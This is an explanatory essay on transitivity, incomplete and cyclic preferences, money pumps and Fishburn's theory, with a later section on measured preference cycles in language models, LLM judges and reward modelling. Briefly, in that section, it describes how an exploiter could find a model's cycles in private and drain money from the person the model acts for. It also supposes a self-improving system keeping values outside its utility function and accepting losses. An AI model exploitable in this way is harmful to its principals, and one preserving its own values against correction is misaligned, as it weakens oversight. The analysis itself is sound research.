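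The rule made Alice refuse a setting she preferred. Thornley argues that someone with incomplete preferences never has to do this if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if she preferred B to C and the rule excluded B because she preferred A to B. By transitivity, she would then also prefer A to C. But she would have foreseen being left with two options worse than A, so she would not have turned A down.

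Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences does not extend to cyclic ones. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she may turn down A in the hope of getting C. The rule then requires her to take C, although she prefers B to C.

It does extend to some failures of transitivity that are not cycles. Suppose that she prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. She trades A for C, and someone then offers her B in exchange for C and a penny, followed by A in exchange for B and another penny. If she accepts both offers, she has A again but is two pennies poorer. But she foresees that accepting B would lead her to pay for A as well, so her choice is between C and A minus two pennies. She has no preference between those, so she may keep C.

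Petersen supports Thornley's conclusion with a formal choice rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The rule is meant to ensure that an agent with incomplete preferences never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, which is a stronger guarantee than never being forced into a sure loss.

Money-pump arguments are therefore strongest against strict cycles. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the full version of transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. For continuity, *Money-Pump Arguments* provides only something close to a money pump. Even if all these arguments succeeded, they would rely on premises about rational choice, such as decision-tree separability, which a critic can reject without making a mathematical mistake.

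### Representations under weaker conditions

If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are acyclic, there is still a function that respects every strict preference. One such function scores each option by the length of the longest chain of strict preferences leading down from it. Every chain ends, because there are finitely many options and no cycles. If A ≻ B, putting A at the top of any chain that starts at B makes it one step longer, so A scores higher. But the preferences can't be recovered from the scores. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ~ C, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the same as if the agent preferred A to C.

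Acyclicity is also enough for a basic kind of choice. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) states that every non-empty subset of a finite set of options contains at least one unbeaten option exactly when strict preference is acyclic.

Independence brings back more of the standard theory. Suppose that an agent has finitely many strict preferences between lotteries, and that applying independence to them repeatedly never produces a cycle. Then some expected utility function gives the preferred lottery the higher value in every case. If there were no such function, a standard result in linear algebra implies that mixing the preferred lotteries in some proportions would give exactly the same lottery as mixing the less preferred ones in those proportions. Replacing each preferred lottery with its less preferred counterpart, one at a time, would then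 make the mixture worse at every step but end at the original mixture, which would be a cycle.

In a semiorder, the agent prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a threshold δ. This keeps more information about outcomes that involve no risk, and the agent still has a utility function. Once she faces risk, however, she violates independence, another axiom of the expected utility theorem. Suppose the expected utility of X exceeds that of Y by 1.5δ, so she prefers X. Replacing each lottery with an even chance of it and the same third outcome reduces the difference to 0.75δ, so she becomes indifferent.

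For people with incomplete preferences, Bradley recommends a condition that is stronger than acyclicity but weaker than full transitivity. The condition, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed, forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains at least one strict preference. Suzumura proved that one can fill in the gaps to get a complete and transitive ranking exactly when this condition holds, so it is exactly what Richard Jeffrey's milder demand requires. When preferences are complete, the condition is equivalent to full transitivity.

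Bradley's illustration is a teacher who has only a range for each student's marks and treats overlapping ranges as equal.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

A teacher ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Full transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but their marks overlap in both subjects, and Bradley thinks the teacher may leave them unranked relative to each other. If she has to choose one of the three for a prize, no one ranks above Ann or Carol. Bradley's own choice rule also excludes Carol, because she ranks equally with Bob and Bob ranks below Ann.

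If preferences are transitive but incomplete, a single utility function cannot represent them. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) considers someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom pizza but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If a single function treated each lack of preference as equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom, so pepperoni could not rank above mushroom. Two functions can represent her preferences. One ranks the toppings anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom, and the other pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy. She prefers one topping to another exactly when both functions rank it higher, which is true only of pepperoni over mushroom.

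For any transitive preferences over a finite set of options, some set of utility functions represents them in this way. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended the idea to lotteries in 2004. If preferences satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, an agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

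Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings of pains work like such a set, since one pain is worse than another only if all the rankings agree that it is.

### Numbers for a cycle

Veit lists the economist Peter Fishburn among those who have proposed alternatives to transitivity. Fishburn's theory, developed in the 1980s, allows strict cycles by giving a number to each pair of options instead of to each option. This number, φ(x, y), is the advantage of x over y, and x ≻ y exactly when it is greater than 0. The advantage of y over x is the same number with the opposite sign, a property called skew-symmetry. For lotteries, φ is the average advantage when each lottery's prize is drawn independently, so φ is bilinear, meaning linear in each lottery. If φ(x, y) always equals u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to expected utility.

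Suppose that A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, each with an advantage of 1, and let E be the lottery that gives each option a one-third chance. Its advantage over A is

φ(E, A) = ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0.

The first term compares A with itself, the second B with A, and the third C with A. By symmetry, the advantage of E over B and over C is also 0. Since the advantage of E over any lottery is an average of these three numbers, the agent is indifferent between E and every other lottery, so she prefers no lottery to E.

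No other lottery has this property. If a lottery gives A, B and C the probabilities a, b and c, then A's advantage over it is b − c, B's is c − a, and C's is a − b. These add up to 0, so unless all three are 0, at least one is positive and the agent prefers that option to the lottery. All three are 0 only if a, b and c are equal. For the same reason, choosing each move with equal probability is the only strategy in rock, paper, scissors that no other strategy beats on average. Von Neumann proved a theorem about such games which implies that every finite set of options, whatever the advantages between them, has at least one unbeaten lottery.

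Alice's dial with four settings also has an unbeaten lottery, if we take the net benefits and losses in her comparisons as her advantages. The lottery gives her a 37.5 per cent chance of setting 0, a 37.5 per cent chance of setting 2 and a 25 per cent chance of setting 3. Its advantage is 0.25 over setting 1 and 0 over each of the other settings. But whichever setting she draws, she will then prefer another. The unbeaten lottery for the three-option cycle is the same one that left Gustafsson's candidate paying the dean not to make an offer after the draw. Fishburn's theory identifies what a person with cyclic preferences should choose from a fixed menu, but does not stop her from wanting to change her mind afterwards.

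The theory also has to weaken independence. In the cycle with equal advantages, the agent prefers A to B. Suppose she must choose between a lottery with an even chance of A or C and one with an even chance of B or C. The first lottery's advantage over the second is [φ(A, B) + φ(A, C) + φ(C, B) + φ(C, C)]/4 = (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.25. She therefore prefers the second lottery, although the only difference is that it offers B where the first offers A.

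### Redescribing the options

A defender of the theorems might instead deny that there are any cycles. Suppose A chosen over B is a different option from A chosen over C. The three preferences that seemed to form a cycle then concern six options, and no option appears in more than one preference, so there is no cycle. As Gustafsson's reply about A⁻ implied, there must be a limit to distinguishing options in this way, or transitivity would rule nothing out.

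John Broome accepts some redescriptions and not others. His example, from *Weighing Goods* (1991), is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when he could go to the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle unless staying home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying home after turning down Rome. Like Gustafsson, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. So if cowardice gives Maurice a reason to care about the difference, he has four options and no cycle; otherwise he has three options and is irrational.

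According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome argues that if the alternatives affect how an agent perceives an option, the option's description should include this, and if they do not affect the option at all, its value should stay the same. Veit reports Paul Anand's objection that defenders of transitivity are then assuming that preferences cannot change when someone adds or removes options, so a person with cyclic preferences has not made a mistake in logic.

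Broome's limit keeps the axiom from being empty, but transitivity alone then cannot settle whether anyone is irrational, because we must also know which differences it is rational to care about. On Quinn's dial, it is hard to find a difference that would reconcile the man's preferences with transitivity. The pain and money at setting 20 are the same whether he compares it with 21 or with 0, and a bare wish not to have turned down something better is the kind of concern that Gustafsson considers irrational.

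Yudkowsky considers a similar explanation in Allais's problem, where a person might say she chose as she did because she values the feeling of certainty. He accepts that such a feeling can matter but doubts that a minute of it is worth giving up a chance at millions of dollars. His limit is weaker than Broome's because he allows the extra value and questions only its size.

### Utility over whole histories

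A more extreme redescription assigns utility to entire histories, giving 1 to the history of everything an agent does in her life and 0 to every other possible history. She then maximises utility whatever she does. On this description, the candidate who paid the dean $60 to get her first contract back wanted exactly that sequence of trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the point to Shah and concludes that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence.

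Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains why people who pay to end up where they started have not always been exploited. A person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

Grace replies that one can always invent preferences that fit an agent's behaviour, but whether the agent is coherent depends on the preferences she actually has. The traveller can say what she enjoyed about Paris. The candidate cares about titles and salaries, and nothing suggests that she wanted to hand money to the dean. The self-torturer says that he would give back his fortune to return to 0, which would be strange if he had wanted the whole climb to 1,000 for its own sake.

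This reply requires evidence about an agent's aims beyond the one history being examined, such as what she says or how she chooses in other circumstances. Someone who identifies preferences with patterns of choice can use some of this evidence, because a pattern includes the choices the agent would have made if the offers had been different. But they must also decide in advance which features of an outcome count. Going round the cycle at a cost is a failure if utility depends only on the final title and salary. No single sequence of choices can count as a failure, however, if utility can depend on anything in the history.

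### What each verdict would do to the theorems

If the small-step arguments rest on a mistake, the expected utility theorem remains a standard for the corrected preferences, but it does not determine which preference to correct. Reversing any one preference in a three-option cycle produces a transitive ranking, and each of the three possible reversals makes a different option the best. Someone who rejects Tradeoffs in the spectrum of pains may also have to reject continuity, which implies that some chance of torture is small enough to accept in order to avoid a hangnail that is otherwise certain. They can keep continuity if they think there is a limit on how bad a lasting hangnail can be, but not if they think torture is infinitely worse than a hangnail.

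If the steps are vague, the theorem can hold on every acceptable way of making the agent's attitudes precise, as it could for the three curves based on Elson's model of the self-torturer. A supervaluationist still counts the self-torturer's preferences as complete, because on every curve he weakly prefers one of any two settings to the other, though which one can differ from curve to curve.

Incommensurability has a larger effect because it makes completeness false. Representing the agent's preferences then takes a set of utility functions, and she can rank two options only when all the functions agree on their order. Her strict preferences can remain transitive, and if Thornley is right, nobody can use a money pump to force her to complete her preferences.

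If preferences contain a real cycle, neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's applies to any set of options that includes it. A critic of transitivity cannot keep expected utility everywhere except in a few unusual cases such as Quinn's dial, because independence extends the cycle to lotteries over the same options. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, independence implies the same cycle among three lotteries that offer a one in a million chance of A, B and C respectively and are otherwise identical. The critic therefore has to weaken independence as well, as Fishburn does.

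In Fishburn's theory, Alice's preference between two settings can reverse when she is offered only a small chance of either. Suppose she will stay at setting 0 unless she wins a draw, and must choose which setting she would move to if she won. She prefers setting 2 to setting 1 when she can have either for certain, but she prefers a 10 per cent chance of 1 to a 10 per cent chance of 2. For any chance below 25 per cent, she ranks the settings 1, 2, 0, 3 from best to worst, and the cycle disappears. But this ranking depends on how each setting compares with setting 0, where she stays if she loses. If she would stay at setting 3 instead, she ranks small chances of the same four settings in a different order, with setting 0 at the top.

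## Transitivity in artificial agents

As Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems*, nobody has proved that an agent must maximise expected utility or else accept an avoidable loss. Capable AI systems might come to maximise it anyway, because developers would replace systems that kept losing money, and a system able to improve itself might correct its own preferences. Whether these pressures would also remove cyclic preferences depends on who exploits the systems that have them and on what those systems' training rewards. Researchers can measure how often cycles occur in language models by asking the models to make thousands of choices between pairs of options.

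### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives as the reason that an agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. The simplest such weakness is a circular preference.

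If the argument is sound, it tells us something about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Harris, summarising Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), lists three claims that would together make such systems predictable:

- AI systems will avoid exploitation.
- Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
- We can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

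Bales argues that all three are false. Cyclic preferences give some reason to doubt each of them.

To run a money pump, an exploiter has to find a cycle, control the order of the offers and profit from the fees. Few people will meet an exploiter like Gustafsson's dean. An AI system is an easier target, because many copies of the same model may be trading at once, and anyone with access to the model can search for a cycle in private first. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that a counterparty could use a model's cycles to take money from the person it acts for. But a cycle loses the agent no money if nobody trades the options in it. *AI prediction case study 5* argues more generally that an agent may be exploitable in theory without being exploited much in practice. It adds that an agent that becomes a utility maximiser could permanently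 lose any values it left out of its utility function. A self-improving system might therefore prefer to accept a few losses.

Training against losses would not necessarily remove the cycles either. Suppose a trading agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and its developers penalise it whenever it pays for something it could have kept for free. Training might reverse one of the three preferences, or it might teach the agent never to take an option it likes less than one it has given up, or to stop dealing with anyone who makes a third offer. Any of these would protect it from an ordinary series of trades, so the developers could not tell from its training record which it had learned. They could find out by offering it each pair separately, with no earlier trades to take into account.

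So an agent can keep its cyclic preferences and still avoid many losses by following a policy, though Gustafsson's lottery ticket case shows that such a policy does not work everywhere. The policy also requires a memory of past trades. A language model that starts every conversation afresh has no record of what it gave up in the last one, so an exploiter could spread the trades over several conversations.

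We can predict little from knowing that a system maximises expected utility unless we also know its utility function, and even measured utilities may not be enough. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated language models' utilities from pairwise choices, then asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the estimated utilities help predict what the models choose, but it leaves many choices unexplained.

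### How often language models' choices cycle

In a study from February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, to choose between two outcomes at a time by replying only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models scored higher on a test of general knowledge, and for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent.

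Random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight ways to answer three pairwise questions are cycles. The largest models were therefore far more consistent than chance. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a 1 per cent rate would mean about 207,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one that involves things people can trade.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure in June with seven newer models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. On average, utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of its other choices. The models also passed transitivity checks.

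Tversky's gambles are a harder test, since he designed them to produce cycles. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave his gambles and two similar sets to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They collected 60,000 choices and tested them for majority cycles and for violations of Regenwetter and colleagues' mixture model. Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those 11 were tests of the mixture model. All 11 results came from versions that Meta had trained for conversation or for following instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

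However, a model can pass these tests without having any preferences. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first gamble would seem to choose each gamble half the time, which satisfies both conditions.

In July 2026 Buchanan and Foster reported on twelve models that chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the models put, on average, more than 95 per cent of their probability on one position. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by averaging over both orders. When Claude 4.5 Haiku preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third, as transitivity requires, 85.7 per cent of the time. For the other eleven models the figure was at least 95.7 per cent, and it was 100 per cent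 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

Correcting for the order of the options is right when measuring a model's preferences, but someone trying to exploit the model can choose which option to list first. If position settles close choices, the model might accept a long series of swaps that each leave it slightly worse off, even though its corrected preferences contain no cycle.

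### One ranking, several or none

Averaging can also create a transitive ranking that appears in none of the original choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues found this in November 2026 with five models running without step-by-step reasoning: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. The models read two short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse one. Each described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, giving 21 pairs of principles. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, or 60 sets across the five models.

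Wasson and colleagues read each model's probability of answering "1" or "2" directly, instead of estimating it from repeated answers as experimenters do with people. In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Random choices would do so in about one set in 416, so the models' choices were far from random. But only 13 sets fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, and the model followed one ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only eight sets. Six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

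Reversing the order of the two descriptions also changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both kinds of transitivity and had very similar rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

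Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers across orders of presentation, so the low rate of cycles they found applies to averaged preferences, not to the answers a user gets by asking each question once, in one order.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a single model contains several transitive orderings, much like an adviser whose favourite meeting place depends on where she has just taught. They tested seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In the last task, GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman,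 and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues' main test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x must beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition significantly. They conclude that a single ranking with random noise cannot explain the choices if the noise is the same for every option.

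That proviso matters because Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between options. Suppose three options have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first two scores hardly vary, and the third has a standard deviation of 10. The first option almost always beats the second but beats the third only about 58 per cent of the time. This breaks the strict condition even though the options can be ranked by their average scores. The better evidence for several orderings is that a mixture of them often predicted held-out choices more accurately than a single ranking did, especially for the half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

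The factual tasks also show that inconsistency need not come from conflicting values. "Has a larger population than" is transitive, yet four of the seven models seemed to have more than one ranking of the cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the most common one. Such inconsistencies are factual mistakes, and nobody would cite them as evidence against transitivity.

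### Forced choices and missing preferences

All these experiments make the model choose, so they cannot easily detect a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive and consistent answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that may only reply "A" or "B" cannot report a gap.

*Utility Engineering* also reported that GPT-4o's choices valued human lives differently depending on nationality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this in March 2025 by asking GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. It is not obvious which format better reflects the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, so the neutral answers could reflect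 training to say the acceptable thing. But the result shows that the ranking appears only when the model cannot give a neutral answer.

*Mind the Gap* (January 2026) found that when 24 models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their stated preferences, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of their answers were neutral. These answers may express indifference or a gap. Researchers could tell which by making one option slightly worse, like the blemished apple, and asking again. The difference matters for the exploitation argument because Thornley's defence of agents with incomplete preferences applies to gaps but not to indifference.

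Asking for prices does not avoid the problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (August 2026) had six models estimate how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, they should be indifferent to exchanging the first for the second plus $50. The payments the models estimated for such exchanges differed greatly from the gaps between their prices, and no single utility function could reproduce both. Alice needed a check like this when she priced the settings on her dial.

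### A ladder of seven steps

None of these experiments gives a model a long series of small steps, each with a benefit and a slight drawback. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar come closest in *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026). They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven versions from least to most attractive. They kept 100 ladders after checking that the order was clear. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement.

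Across 16 models and settings, this held for an average of 59.5 per cent of the seven-step curves. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3 per cent of the time. Turning on step-by-step reasoning usually helped, as the percentage of curves that never fell shows:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
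| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

In the GPT-5.4 family the middle-sized model did best, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale.

These figures overstate the number of cycles. A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps, so an independent chance of about one in twelve at each step would produce the 59.5 per cent. A fall also indicates a cycle only if the worse version wins most of its comparisons with the other statement and the better version loses most of them. A drop in the winning rate from 70 to 65 per cent doesn't meet this condition, because the model still prefers both versions to the other statement.

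The measure also favours models that give the same answer every time, since a flat curve never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat. It may also partly explain why only 10.1 per cent of curves passed for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues scored that model from exact probabilities, so even a tiny drop counted against it.

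A ladder differs from the self-torturer's dial because each step up is an improvement with no drawback. Buchanan and Foster's portfolios can include a drawback, since a higher return may come with more risk. An experimenter could arrange them in a series, each with a slightly higher return and slightly more risk than the last, and compare a model's choices between neighbours with its choice between the two ends. The experimenter could then let the model move up the series one step at a time, with a record of where it had been, and see whether it stops.

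### Models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better, both to rank other models and to produce training data. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (February 2025) reported that GPT-4-Turbo made nontransitive judgements in all four of the comparisons it examined. These judgements were generally more common when the models being compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent throughout.

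This affects rankings that compare every model with one fixed baseline. Chawla and colleagues note that the order can then depend on which model is the baseline, just as Alice's best setting depended on where she measured from.

*ELSPR* (May 2025) proposes a method for removing nontransitive preferences from the data used to train judges, after earlier attempts with six different prompts had brought only limited improvement. Filtering makes the data more consistent, but one cannot tell from a cycle which of its judgements is wrong. Testing whether a judge trained on the filtered data is also more accurate would require a measure other than its own consistency.

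### One score for each answer

Even if the judgements contain cycles, the usual way of learning from them cannot represent one. Developers commonly train a reward model, which scores possible answers, and then train the language model to give answers with high scores. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer y a score r(y) and sets

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

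Whichever answer has the higher score wins more than half the time. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C), so the model rules out cycles whatever the data contain.

Suppose that people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 per cent of the time.

| Comparison | People's choices | Scores that fit the first two rows | Best scores for all three rows |
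|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| B beats C | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| C beats A | 60% | 31% | 50% |

To match the first two rows, the scores must give A odds of 3 to 2 over B, and B the same odds over C. In this model odds multiply along a chain, so A has odds of 9 to 4 over C and should win 69 per cent of the time, but it wins 40 per cent. If all three comparisons are equally common in the data, the model fits best by giving the answers equal scores and predicting 50 per cent for every comparison.

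The problem would be hard to notice during training, because the equal scores give a prediction error of 0.693 on the standard measure, only slightly above the 0.673 for someone who knew the true percentages. The outcome also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If they have plenty of data on A against B and B against C but hardly any on C against A, the reward model will rank A highest and C lowest, and training will favour A over C even though most people prefer C.

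This can happen even if no rater has cyclic preferences, as with Condorcet's voters. Fifteen people could produce exactly these percentages if four rank the answers ABC, four BCA and four CAB, and the remaining three people each hold a different one of the other three orders. In that case, a single score hides a disagreement between people. If the cycle comes from careless mistakes instead, removing it may do no harm.

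Some newer methods don't assume that each answer has a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, from May 2026, builds on the General Preference Model, which scores each pair of answers with a skew-symmetric function s(y, y′), as Fishburn's theory does for each pair of options. A simple version gives each answer two coordinates and sets s(y, y′) = y₁y′₂ − y₂y′₁. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle then form a cycle in which each beats the next.

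When preferences are cyclic, there may be no best answer to train a model towards. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains it towards a way of answering that no alternative beats on average. In the example, this means giving A, B and C equally often, which is the same unbeaten lottery as in Fishburn's theory. It also has the same drawback, because whichever answer a user receives, there is another that people prefer to it 60 per cent of the time.

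It may therefore help to separate the part of people's preferences that a ranking can capture from the part that is cyclic, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* aims to do. Suppose that, among three answers, A has an advantage of 0.8 over B, B has 0.5 over C, and C has −0.1 over A. The average, 0.4, is the cyclic part. Subtracting it from each advantage leaves 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, which add up to zero and so match the differences between scores of 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. When each answer beats the next 60 per cent of the time, subtracting the average leaves zero for every pair, which is why the best scores were equal.
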